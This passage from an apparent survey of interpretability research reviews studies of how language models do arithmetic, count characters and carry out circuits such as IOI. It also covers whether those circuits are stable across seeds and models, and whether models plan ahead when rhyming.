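
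"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" used patching to test whether GPT-J adds numbers using a helical representation of them. It ran GPT-J on an addition problem with one number changed, then replaced the changed number's representation with a nine-value helix fit of the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own representation of the original number and 6.13 for the nine directions in which the representations vary most. Removing the helix from GPT-J hurt addition about as much as removing the number's entire representation.

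The layers then divide the work. Heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

The helix also fit worse than the nine-direction baseline on some other tasks, including integer division, and the sum helix mattered less in Llama3.1-8B. There is therefore strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition, but weaker evidence that it adds by rotation.

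Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between the models can't explain why one found rules and the other found a curve. Most of the disagreement disappears if the neurons apply thresholds to positions on the helix. Suppose a neuron receives the sum s as cos(2π(s − 5)/10), which equals 1 when s ends in 5 and 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6. If the neuron fires only above 0.9, it responds only to sums that end in 5, and a plot of its activity will look like a rule about last digits. Ten such neurons, one per digit, would look like ten unrelated rules even though they all use the same circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted sums of such waves to the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons. Replacing the actual inputs with these fits preserved about 75% of the performance.

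A transcoder divides the circle in the same way, because the sparsity penalty encourages it to cover a curve with separate features that each respond to one segment. The attribution-graph researchers at Anthropic acknowledge that their features may not divide the calculation in the simplest way, and they suspect that some weaker features with repeating patterns are by-products of a periodic representation. But they also found features for sums that start with 9 or 95, which the waves don't describe. The helix therefore leaves out part of what the model represents, and neither description replaces the other.

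Hanna and colleagues had found that the inputs to GPT-2 small's late MLP layers lay along a curve in order of start year. But removing the directions that contained this curve had little effect on the model's performance. Erasing all the information about the year that a linear method could read from the heads' outputs reduced the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. In GPT-J, by contrast, removing the helix was very damaging. GPT-2 small may not use the curve, or it may carry the same information in directions that Hanna and colleagues left in place, since they removed only the few that a two-dimensional plot had revealed. Fitting the nine-part helix to GPT-2 small's start years and removing that would be a closer comparison.

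### Counting characters on a line

A production model compares quantities when it predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, where a line ends when the next word won't fit. If the width is 60 characters and the line already has 55, a line break should come before "aluminium", because a space and nine letters would bring the total to 65. A language model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to keep track of the lengths itself.

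Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Haiku represents character counts along curves in a low-dimensional space. Sparse features divide each curve into segments, with each feature active only for a limited range of counts. Viewed alone, the features would look like separate rules such as "about 40 characters so far", much like the rules in the addition graph. The researchers also looked at the curves and could see that the features were pieces of them.

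Gurnee and colleagues also found that attention heads transform these curves to estimate how many characters remain before the end of the line. Haiku's heads take part in the comparison, whereas the heads in GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit only pass the start year to the MLP layers, which make the comparison. An attribution graph that treats attention as fixed could miss some of the computation in Haiku's heads, and Gurnee and colleagues used QK attribution as well. The tasks differ too much to say whether GPT-2 small's heads can't take part in comparisons or just don't need to in the greater-than task.

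T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* adapts the same line-wrapping task to open models and reports that larger models aren't necessarily better at placing line breaks. Some sparse autoencoder features in these models respond most strongly at one position and less on either side, so a search for features that rise steadily with the count would miss them. Automatically generated labels also often didn't reflect the features' role in counting, so a reader could overlook a counting circuit in an attribution graph.

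A simple geometric description can also mislead. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that a helix explained 69% of the variation in one model's character counts between 20 and 150, but only 18% between 20 and 300. Fine-tuning the model to match an ideal helix raised the fit on the shorter range to 93%. Fine-tuning it directly on line breaks raised the fit only to 73% but produced smaller errors, averaging 4.6 characters compared with 7.3. A closer fit to the helix therefore does not guarantee more accurate line breaks.

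### The model's arithmetic and the tool's

Attention heads bring the numbers to the position where the model must produce the answer, and MLP layers combine many partial constraints there. Hanna and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small with patching, and Nikankin and colleagues found it in much larger open models by examining neurons. The Haiku graphs show the same pattern, although they show the attention step only indirectly because attention is frozen. The neuron studies didn't use transcoders, so the pattern can't be an artifact of them. Greater-than in GPT-2 small and addition in Haiku share these general steps but differ in detail, because only addition needs a lookup stage.

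The number of rules the calculation divides into depends much more on the tool. In GPT-2 small, the CLT had features for a single start year, although the neurons had given a smoother picture of the same behaviour. Researchers who began with GPT-J's neurons described its arithmetic as a set of rules, while those who began with its representation of numbers described it as movement along a helix. We therefore can't count the rules Haiku has learned by counting its addition features. The interventions show that the "6 plus 9" features control the last digit, but they would give the same result whether Haiku stores an addition table or its features are segments of a circle.

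Fitting a helix to the representations of 36 and 59 in Haiku would help separate these possibilities. If moving one number along the circle with T = 10 changed the last digit smoothly from one value to the next, the lookup features would probably be segments of a curve. If the answer depended on something the circle leaves out, the table would be a better description. Goodfire's comparison is easier to complete because its features and the 2023 neurons belong to the same small model. Researchers could rank both with the same measure over all the start years and see how much of the difference remains.

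## Whether heads keep their roles across tasks, training runs and models

The term "name mover" describes what three heads did on one kind of sentence in one trained copy of GPT-2 small. Such a label can mislead because the head may do other jobs on other text, or another model may solve the same task without a head like it. A motif should recur across both tasks and models.

### Heads shared between two tasks

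In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared GPT-2 medium's circuits for IOI and Colored Objects, a task that lists several objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. About 78% of the heads in the two circuits overlapped.

GPT-2 medium named the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers so that the colour circuit behaved like the IOI circuit, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is stronger evidence than the overlap between the circuits, because they used what the heads do on one task to predict how to improve another. The result shows that "name mover" is too narrow a label for a head that also copies colours. But both tasks require the model to pick one of several candidate words in the prompt, so the result is little evidence of what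 these heads do on tasks without such a choice.

### Heads in Haiku that test whether two things fit

Haiku reuses heads on two tasks that have much less in common. Kamath and colleagues asked it to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", but "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". They expected Haiku to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it does.

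In the graph for the "yellow" prompt, the answer "Yes" traced back to "correct answer" features, then to a feature for plausible properties of things. In the "red" graph, "No" traced back to features for false statements about equalities, then to a feature for discordant statements. Yet the "plausible" and "discordant" features both received strong input from the word "banana". The features active on "banana" differed slightly between the prompts, but these differences did not explain the opposite answers.

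The difference was in the heads that carried the information. On the "yellow" prompt, one set of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, carried it from "banana" to the colour word. On the "red" prompt, a different set, the discordance heads, did so. QK attributions showed what made each set attend. The same heads behaved in the corresponding way on the prompt "18+5=23?", which Haiku answers with "Yes", and on "18+6=23?", which it answers with "No":

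| Query side | Key side | Effect on concordance heads' attention score | Effect on discordance heads' attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | "banana" | raises it | lowers it |
| "red" | "banana" | lowers it | raises it |
| numbers separated by an interval of 5 | "5" | raises it | lowers it |
| numbers separated by an interval of 5 | "6" | lowers it | raises it |

A concordance head's OV step converts features for the attributes of a banana into the "plausible property" feature at the colour word, and a discordance head's OV step converts them into the "discordant statement" feature. A name mover's attention determines which word it copies, but the attention of these heads is itself the result of the test, since a head that doesn't attend to "banana" writes little. An ordinary attribution graph would miss the test.

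Kamath and colleagues tested this account by changing only the query-side input to the two sets of heads. On the "yellow" prompt, they turned one "yellow" feature down and one "red" feature up. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No" at moderate steering strength. Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind also reversed an answer, and scaling up several together strengthened the effect.

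Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the model accepts the statement only if it passes every check. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from its size alone, but has to check more than size to accept an answer. The asymmetry could also have a more mundane cause, such as a difference in how strongly the two kinds of head normally write to the residual stream.

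In the arithmetic case, Haiku surprisingly doesn't seem to use its features for computing sums. At "23", it has features that respond to numbers five apart. These match the "5" in the question, so Haiku can accept the equation without working out 18 + 5. The evidence is weaker than in the banana case because Kamath and colleagues report attention patterns and QK attributions for the sum but no intervention.

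They also found a sign of a general role that doesn't depend on any prompt. An attention score can be written as

score = xᵀ W y

where x is the residual stream at the query position, y is the residual stream at the key position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If x and y both point along an eigenvector of W with a positive eigenvalue, the score rises. If the eigenvalue is negative, it falls. The eigenvalues skew positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. So the first kind of head tends to attend where the content of the two positions agrees, and the second where it doesn't.

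The caution about labels that describe a head's role on one prompt applies here too. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion about these heads preliminary, and they don't yet know which properties the heads can check. But the label seems more likely to last than "name mover" because, like "induction head" and "copy suppression", it describes an operation rather than the subject matter of one task. The study also cites work on open models that used patching to find "consistency heads" in the early to middle layers, so the function may not be unique to Haiku.

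### Pythia models of different sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked the circuits for several tasks, including IOI and greater-than, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each ability, and the kinds of head that support it, appeared after a similar amount of training text regardless of model size. During training, a head could lose its role and another could take it over, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same and often reappeared in models of other sizes.

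This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to apply a finding from GPT-2 small to a larger model, but the test was favourable. The Pythia models were built for comparison and share a design and a training text, whereas production models differ from GPT-2 small in both.

### Retrained copies of GPT-2 small

Researchers can also train models of the same size on the same text and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. If circuits differ even then, some of the differences between GPT-2 and larger models are due to chance.

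He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ran this test on IOI. They used OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that researchers at Stanford had trained from different seeds. Each trial paired two prompts that were identical except for which name they repeated, so the two prompts had different answers. The researchers took a set of heads S, replaced the heads' outputs at the last word of one prompt with their outputs from the other, and counted a success if the model now preferred the other prompt's answer. If μ(S) is the success rate, the size of the circuit at a threshold τ is

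M = the number of heads in the smallest set S with μ(S) > τ

They computed μ(S) on 2,048 prompt pairs for every single head, for every one of the 10,296 pairs of heads, and for all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in each model. With τ at 90%, the smallest sufficient sets were:

| Model | Heads (layer.head, counting from zero) | Success rate | Best rate with one head fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
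| GPT-2 small | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% | 46.6% |
| seed 21 | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% | 42.3% |
| seed 49 | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% | 37.5% |
| seed 81 | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% | 47.7% |
| seed 343 | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% | 31.4% |
| seed 777 | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% | 29.0% |

All six models choose the right name on at least 98.9% of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the three heads are among the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found. In each retrained copy, exactly one pair of heads is sufficient, and the pair is different in every copy.

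These differences are smaller than they look. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, since reordering the heads doesn't change what the layer computes, so there is no reason to expect head 8.6 to do the same thing in two models. The layers are quite consistent. All five copies have one head of the pair in layer 8. The other is in layer 10 in four copies and layer 9 in the fifth. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and its name movers are in layers 9 and 10. The copies may therefore rely on one head of each kind, although He and colleagues did not test what the heads in the copies do.

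The contrast between GPT-2 small and the Stanford copies is not due to the seed alone. The copies also divide each layer's attention scores by a number that grows with depth, which GPT-2 small doesn't do, and they were trained on a public imitation of OpenAI's training text. Only the comparison among the five copies isolates the effect of the seed.

The number of heads also depends on the threshold. At 95%, three of the copies still need two heads, the other two need three, and GPT-2 small needs four of its 14 candidates. He and colleagues also traced the copy with seed 21 through the second half of its training. Its task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%, but its circuit size at the 95% threshold went from two heads to three and back to two. The size changed because the best pair of heads fell from 95.8% to 93.7% and then rose to 96.3%, so the circuit itself may hardly have changed.

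GPT-2 small clears the 90% threshold by half a percentage point. With 2,048 prompt pairs, the standard error of that rate is about 0.65 points, so a new sample of prompts could easily put the model at four heads. He and colleagues show that this problem is common. The usual practice is to estimate a success rate on 100 prompts and read the answer off it. When a claim about circuit size was false by half a point, this method accepted the claim 38% of the time, and it still did so 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts.

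In a stricter statistical test of seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, a handful of heads at the last word was enough to carry the IOI answer in every model. At the 90% threshold, the smallest model needed exactly three of its 480 heads, and the largest needed between two and seven of its 784. The same intervention therefore finds a compact group of answer-carrying heads in models up to about 60 times the size of GPT-2 small. The number of heads needed doesn't follow model size in any simple way. To recall a country's capital, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion need three.

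### Which heads change most when a model is retrained

IOI is only one task, and its S-inhibition heads might be unusually changeable or stable. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared heads without choosing a task. They trained 26 small architectures, most of them 50 times from different seeds, and GPT-2 small's architecture five times per configuration. They then measured how similar the heads' attention patterns were on the same 100 prompts.

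For two heads in the same layer of two training runs, they took the cosine similarity of the heads' attention patterns on each prompt and averaged it over prompts. They compared each head with every head in the same layer of the other run and kept the best match:

stability of head h = average over other runs of [ highest similarity between h and any head in the same layer ]

A score of 1 means that every other run contains a head with the same attention pattern. In a typical eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth before rising again. The dip was larger in deeper models. When matches could come from any layer, most heads' best matches were still at a similar depth, though this was less consistent in the middle layers.

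In the eight- and twelve-layer architectures, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the model. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads are in this range. If the heads that steer a circuit are generally at this depth, the part of a circuit that most needs explaining also varies most between training runs.

The dip may occur partly because heads in the middle layers are more specialised. Bali and colleagues found that middle heads resemble the other heads in their own layer less than early and late heads do. A head with similar neighbours is easy to match in another run, even if no specific role has carried over. The score also ignores the OV circuit, so two heads could match because they attend to the same words, even if they write different things.

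Head stability also depends on training choices. Repeating the runs with AdamW, a version of the usual training algorithm that steadily shrinks the model's weights, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models but barely changed how well the models predicted text. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't indicate whether another training run would produce the same heads.

The residual stream was much more stable than the heads that write to it. The comparison used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs geometrically. Different heads can apparently produce similar totals, which would explain why models with different heads give similar answers. Bali and colleagues also report that the less stable heads matter more to performance in later layers, but the supporting correlations are small and noisy.

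### IOI in three models with a billion parameters

A harder test is to change the architecture and training text as well as the seed. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares three models from its companion study, which counted induction heads. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model, is close to OLMo in design and training text.

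Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, using types from the GPT-2 small circuit. Heads that attend from the last word to the indirect object counted as name movers, and heads that attend to the subject counted as S-inhibition heads. The experiment replaced each group's outputs with their averages and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. The changes are in percentage points:

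| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all heads intact | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Without previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Without induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Without name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Without S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most damaging removal was different in each model. Xu concludes that the type of attention pattern behind the answer changes between models, not only which heads are involved. This conclusion goes further than the retraining results and seems to contradict the finding that algorithms carry over between Pythia models.

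The metric explains some of the conflict, but the task doesn't, because both studies used IOI. OLMoE ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, so nearly all its errors happen when some other word, such as a function word, outranks both names. Its accuracy score therefore mostly measures whether it produces a name at all. That would explain how removing the previous-token heads could raise the score by 26 points even though the model almost never confused the names.

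The logit difference between the two names measures the choice between them more directly. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads cuts this difference sharply, from 3.95 to 0.95. Heads that attend to the subject therefore help to separate the names in all three models, which is closer to the GPT-2 account than it appears from the table. Xu interprets the OLMoE result to mean that name movers determine which word ranks first and S-inhibition heads determine by what margin.

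Backup heads may account for another part. Removing the name movers from Pythia 1B raised its accuracy, and Xu infers that they only reflect an answer that earlier heads have already produced. But removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for removing the S-inhibition heads alone. It also made the model prefer the wrong name on average, with a logit difference of −0.47. Removing GPT-2 small's name movers does little damage either, because its backup heads take over. By Xu's criterion, those name movers would hardly count as important, although Xu names them as that model's main mechanism.

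The large effect of removing Pythia's previous-token heads is harder to dismiss as general damage from removing early heads, because removing the same heads did not hurt its performance on greater-than. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads start the chain that leads through the induction heads to the S-inhibition heads. If Pythia used that chain, removing its induction heads should also hurt, but performance fell by only one point. Either the information takes another route in Pythia, or it passes through weaker induction heads that fell below Xu's cutoff.

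Xu compared each group with random heads from the same layers. The first random draw for OLMo's S-inhibition heads raised accuracy, which made the group look infinitely more important than chance. Over ten draws, the accuracy loss for random heads averaged 6.6 points, and the loss for the real group was about five times as large. OLMo's name movers differed much less from random heads. Their loss was 17 points, while the random heads averaged 9.6 with a standard deviation of 8.8. Xu's table of ten draws doesn't include the previous-token heads.

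So the models' design and training text are only two of the possible causes. Xu had one trained copy of each model and acknowledges that the ranking might change with the seed. He and colleagues found that seeds alone can change which heads are sufficient. The two studies also asked different questions, since Tigges and colleagues looked for the same steps across models, while Xu looked for the group of heads whose removal hurt performance most. Two models can follow the same steps but differ in which step has no substitute.

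Xu's figures for GPT-2 don't fit the rest of the literature. Xu reports that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 prefers the right name only 57% of the time, and that models start to solve IOI at about a billion parameters. He et al. measured 99.6% for OpenAI's GPT-2 small, close to the figure Wang et al. had reported, and 100% for a model with 360 million parameters. In the induction study, Xu's 124-million-parameter model was retrained rather than OpenAI's original. If the same is true here, the 57% is specific to that retrained model rather than typical of models its size.

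### When an attention pattern is a poor guide to a head's job

Xu's other tasks show that labels based on attention can easily be wrong. For greater-than, Xu picked the five heads in each model that attended most strongly from the last word to the start year. Removing Pythia's five cut accuracy from 99.6% to about 31%, while removing random heads had no effect. But the five had little in common beyond their role in this task. On a standard test of head types, one was an induction head, one mostly attended to the first token of the text, two did so weakly, and one fitted no type. Pythia's strongest induction head was not among them.

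In a different task, the prompt says where two people live and then asks about one of them. Pythia 1B named the right city 49% of the time. When Xu removed the five heads that attended most to the right city, accuracy rose to 86%. Removing any one of the five also improved accuracy. Four of them are attention sinks, meaning heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of what it is, and Xu thinks their usual output interfered with the answer. Leaving attention sinks out of the selection gave a group of heads that did support the task in Pythia, but in OLMo the same rule excluded the heads that mattered.

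Xu classifies 54% of the heads in Pythia 1B, 68% in OLMoE and 78% in OLMo as attention sinks. Sinks complicate the stability scores that Bali and colleagues report, because two sinks will have very similar attention patterns even if they otherwise behave differently. If their models contain many sinks, the training runs agree less than the scores imply.

Across four tasks and three models, Xu found no two cases in which the same group of heads mattered most and had the same size of effect. Because effects rarely match exactly, this result is weaker than it sounds. In OLMoE, previous-token heads mattered most on three of the four tasks, and Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models build other circuits on top of them. This proposal rests on one model, and on greater-than the effect of previous-token heads was only six points, against five for the task's own heads.

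### What to expect in another model

"The same circuit" can mean several things, and the studies above disagree partly because they use different meanings. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Development:** they form at a similar point in training.
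- **Position:** they are at a similar depth.
- **Relation:** they connect to other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two components the same, and other similarities as further support. Induction heads meet these criteria well. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar times, sit at similar relative depths and always depend on an earlier head that marks the previous token. Trott suggests that they are widespread because they directly help predict the next token and because researchers defined them by operations on tokens rather than by a human concept. By that reasoning, previous-token heads should be common and heads specific to indirect objects should not.

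Trott tested two of the five on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The strongest such head in each model emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between two seeds' training curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and ended with stronger ones. Their depth was less predictable. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the experiment doesn't show that the heads do the same job.

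Trott also found that the timing agreed more closely between larger models, which might suggest that production models resemble each other more than small ones do. Bali and colleagues found that deeper models differ more between runs. These findings can both be true because Trott followed only the strongest head of a simple type, while Bali and colleagues scored every head, including the specialised ones in the middle layers.

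It's reasonable to expect a larger model to do the same job as a circuit found in GPT-2 small, often in a similar order of steps. The relative depth of those steps carries over loosely, but the layer numbers don't. Nor do the particular heads, their exact number, or which of them the model depends on most. Haiku's marking, matching and copying in the "Aunt Sally" sentence fits this expectation. Looking for Haiku's counterpart to head L10H7 makes sense only if it means looking for any head that performs copy suppression.

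Automatic methods might make such predictions unnecessary, because researchers could trace every new model from scratch. Xu recommends a similar approach, in which researchers try the same set of candidate patterns on each model. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits are alike, or they would have only separate descriptions.

The greater stability of the residual stream suggests that the feature pairs QK attribution finds may transfer better than a list of heads. But centred kernel alignment compares whole sets of activations, so it can't show that two models have the same individual features. One test would be to train sparse autoencoders on several of the Stanford copies of GPT-2 small and split the attention scores of their different IOI heads into feature pairs. If the pairs agreed across copies while the heads differed, the motif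 would be defined by the content that the heads match.

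## Mechanisms reported in larger models but not in the GPT-2 studies

The Haiku study describes several mechanisms that have no counterpart in the early hand-traced GPT-2 circuits, including heads that turn a word into its opposite, a chain of two factual steps, and a default of declining to answer. It also found features for a word that Haiku will write several tokens later, and features that respond to the same meaning in different languages. Other groups have since looked for planned words and shared-language features in open models of many sizes. Their results help show whether these mechanisms are missing from the GPT-2 studies because the model was small, because of its training text, or because nobody gave it a task that needed them.

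### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the inputs to "rabbit", they found important features on the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features had positive edges to "say rabbit" features just before the rhyme. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the end.

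The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. In a graph for the word "like", they promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku produced a different transition that suited "habit".

Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating a "green" feature from another poem changed the line's ending only at the line break. The same intervention at any other single token left the ending unchanged. With "rabbit" or "green" injected into a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense with the new word but no longer rhymes. One published line with "rabbit" injected ends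 in "hare", so the features seem to represent the animal as well as the word.

The 70% figure measures how well an artificial plan controls the line, not how often Haiku plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or Haiku may not always plan.

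### Looking ahead in a model of GPT-2's size

Before the Haiku study, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) had looked for something like planning at GPT-2's scale in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* When a model mispredicts a token, training normally adjusts the computation that made the prediction and the computations at earlier positions that fed into it. The adjustments at earlier positions could teach a model to store information that is useless now but helpful later. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments, so that each position learned only to predict its own next token. They call this "myopic" training.

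Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter architecture on 64-token passages. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 nats. The myopic model, which had no incentive to prepare for later tokens, reached 3.40, so it gave the right next token about 11% less probability on average. A model that could not use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept nearly all the benefit of earlier text. They conclude that a model of this size mostly leaves "breadcrumbs", information it computes for the current token that happens to help later.

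The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the researchers continued training existing models instead of training new ones. The experiment measures an average over ordinary text, in which rhymes are rare, so it can't rule out a little planning on special tasks. It suggests that look-ahead is a small part of what GPT-2 does and that the circuit researchers did not overlook a large look-ahead mechanism.

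### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

A probe can often predict a model's future words from its activations, but this isn't enough to show planning. A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict and has nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept, at least one token later than the next.
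- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that the word fits.

Given the prompt "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" before it writes "is". That alone would not be backward planning, because a model can predict "is" without representing the capital.

They tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on short prompts where a small word has to agree with a later one:

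| Next word | Example prompt | Planned word | Result on the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "Someone who handles financial records is" | "accountant" | 0.6B and 1.7B never choose "an"; 14B does in over 80% of cases that need it |
| "is" or "are" | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | "1" | 0.6B and 1.7B fail on "is"; 8B and 14B are perfect |
| "el" or "la" | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" | "pulpo" (octopus) | no model chooses "la" in more than 60% of cases that need it |

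The small models could subtract. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the models still gave the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". They failed because they didn't use the upcoming word to choose the verb before it.

In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph for the first prompt, "accountant" features activate features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero reduced the probability of "an", and multiplying them by five raised it on prompts that the models had got wrong. Multiplying them also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which had fewer active planning features when they failed. Hanna and Ameisen then froze all the other features to test whether "accountant" features raise "an" directly, simply because the two words often occur together. The effects became much weaker, so the planning features evidently work partly through the intermediate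 "say an" features. The interventions did almost nothing on prompts that needed "a", since a model can get those right by always guessing the more common article.

The Spanish failures show that factors other than size matter. Qwen-3 models had far fewer planning features on those prompts, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models' weaker Spanish is the cause. Training also affected the English results. Base models did slightly better than instruction-tuned versions on "an" but much worse on "is".

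### Rhyming without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the same models 985 opening lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its graphs mostly showed the improvisation Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Haiku. Near the end of the second line, "near end of line" features activate and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, which "end of line" features mark. The heads bring the rhyming sound forward, and the model picks a word with that sound. On couplets the models had originally rhymed, suppressing either set of features cut rhyming accuracy below 20% in all but the smallest model.

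This mechanism is close to the GPT-2 motif of fetching an earlier word, except that the heads copy a sound instead of a name.

Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet made the two largest models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, then had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme equally often for both, so the line written under steering did not set up the new rhyme any better than the original did.

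Some graphs contained features for a specific word, such as "night", before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen switched on features of this kind in simple stories, only about 10% of the largest model's outputs included the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to it. They suspect that planning is hard to learn and that models learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their loss. Ordinary training may also weaken the incentive to plan, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

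### Rhymes in other open models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. They object that the Haiku evidence consists of a few persuasive examples that outsiders can't reproduce, because they come from one closed model. Their method needs no transcoder. They average a model's activations over many first lines that end in one rhyme, subtract the average for another rhyme, and add the difference to the activations at a single token. They applied it to 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

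To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line the model had written, then had the model fill the gap using only the remaining words. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. The subject of the first line might explain this, since a poem about the evening is likely to include "night" even without a rhyme. Steering mostly rules this out, because the first line then comes from a different rhyme family, and the steered lines led to the new rhyme almost as often. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning exists from 1 billion parameters upwards and grows with size and instruction tuning.

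Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in their tests. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the rhyme features their search rule identified, while Maar and colleagues shifted the whole average activation. Hanna and Ameisen also kept steering while the model filled in the last word, and strong steering towards the new rhyme could have hidden a modest contribution from the wording.

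Steering at the last word of the first line, the only position that worked in all 23 models, also has a weakness. Changing a model's activations there, especially in the lower layers, is much like changing the word itself, so the model might look up the altered word when it needs a rhyme, without planning ahead. Steering at the line break is a better test, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

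Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions by activation patching in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at one position from one run into the other. These are the shares of completions that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer:

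| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Simple probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of every family, and the signal grew with model size. Only Gemma-3 27B used this signal. In that model, the effect moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, but the contrast is too large to be explained by the small sample, and the steering method gave the same result for the largest models.

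Size alone therefore doesn't explain planning at the line break, since a 70-billion-parameter model lacks it and Gemma2 9B apparently has some. Gemma-3 gives the line break its own token, while Qwen and Llama merge it with the comma before it. This difference in tokenization can't be the whole explanation either, because the smaller Gemma-3 models tokenize the text the same way and don't use the line break to plan. Ma and Rui do not determine why the 27-billion-parameter model differs.

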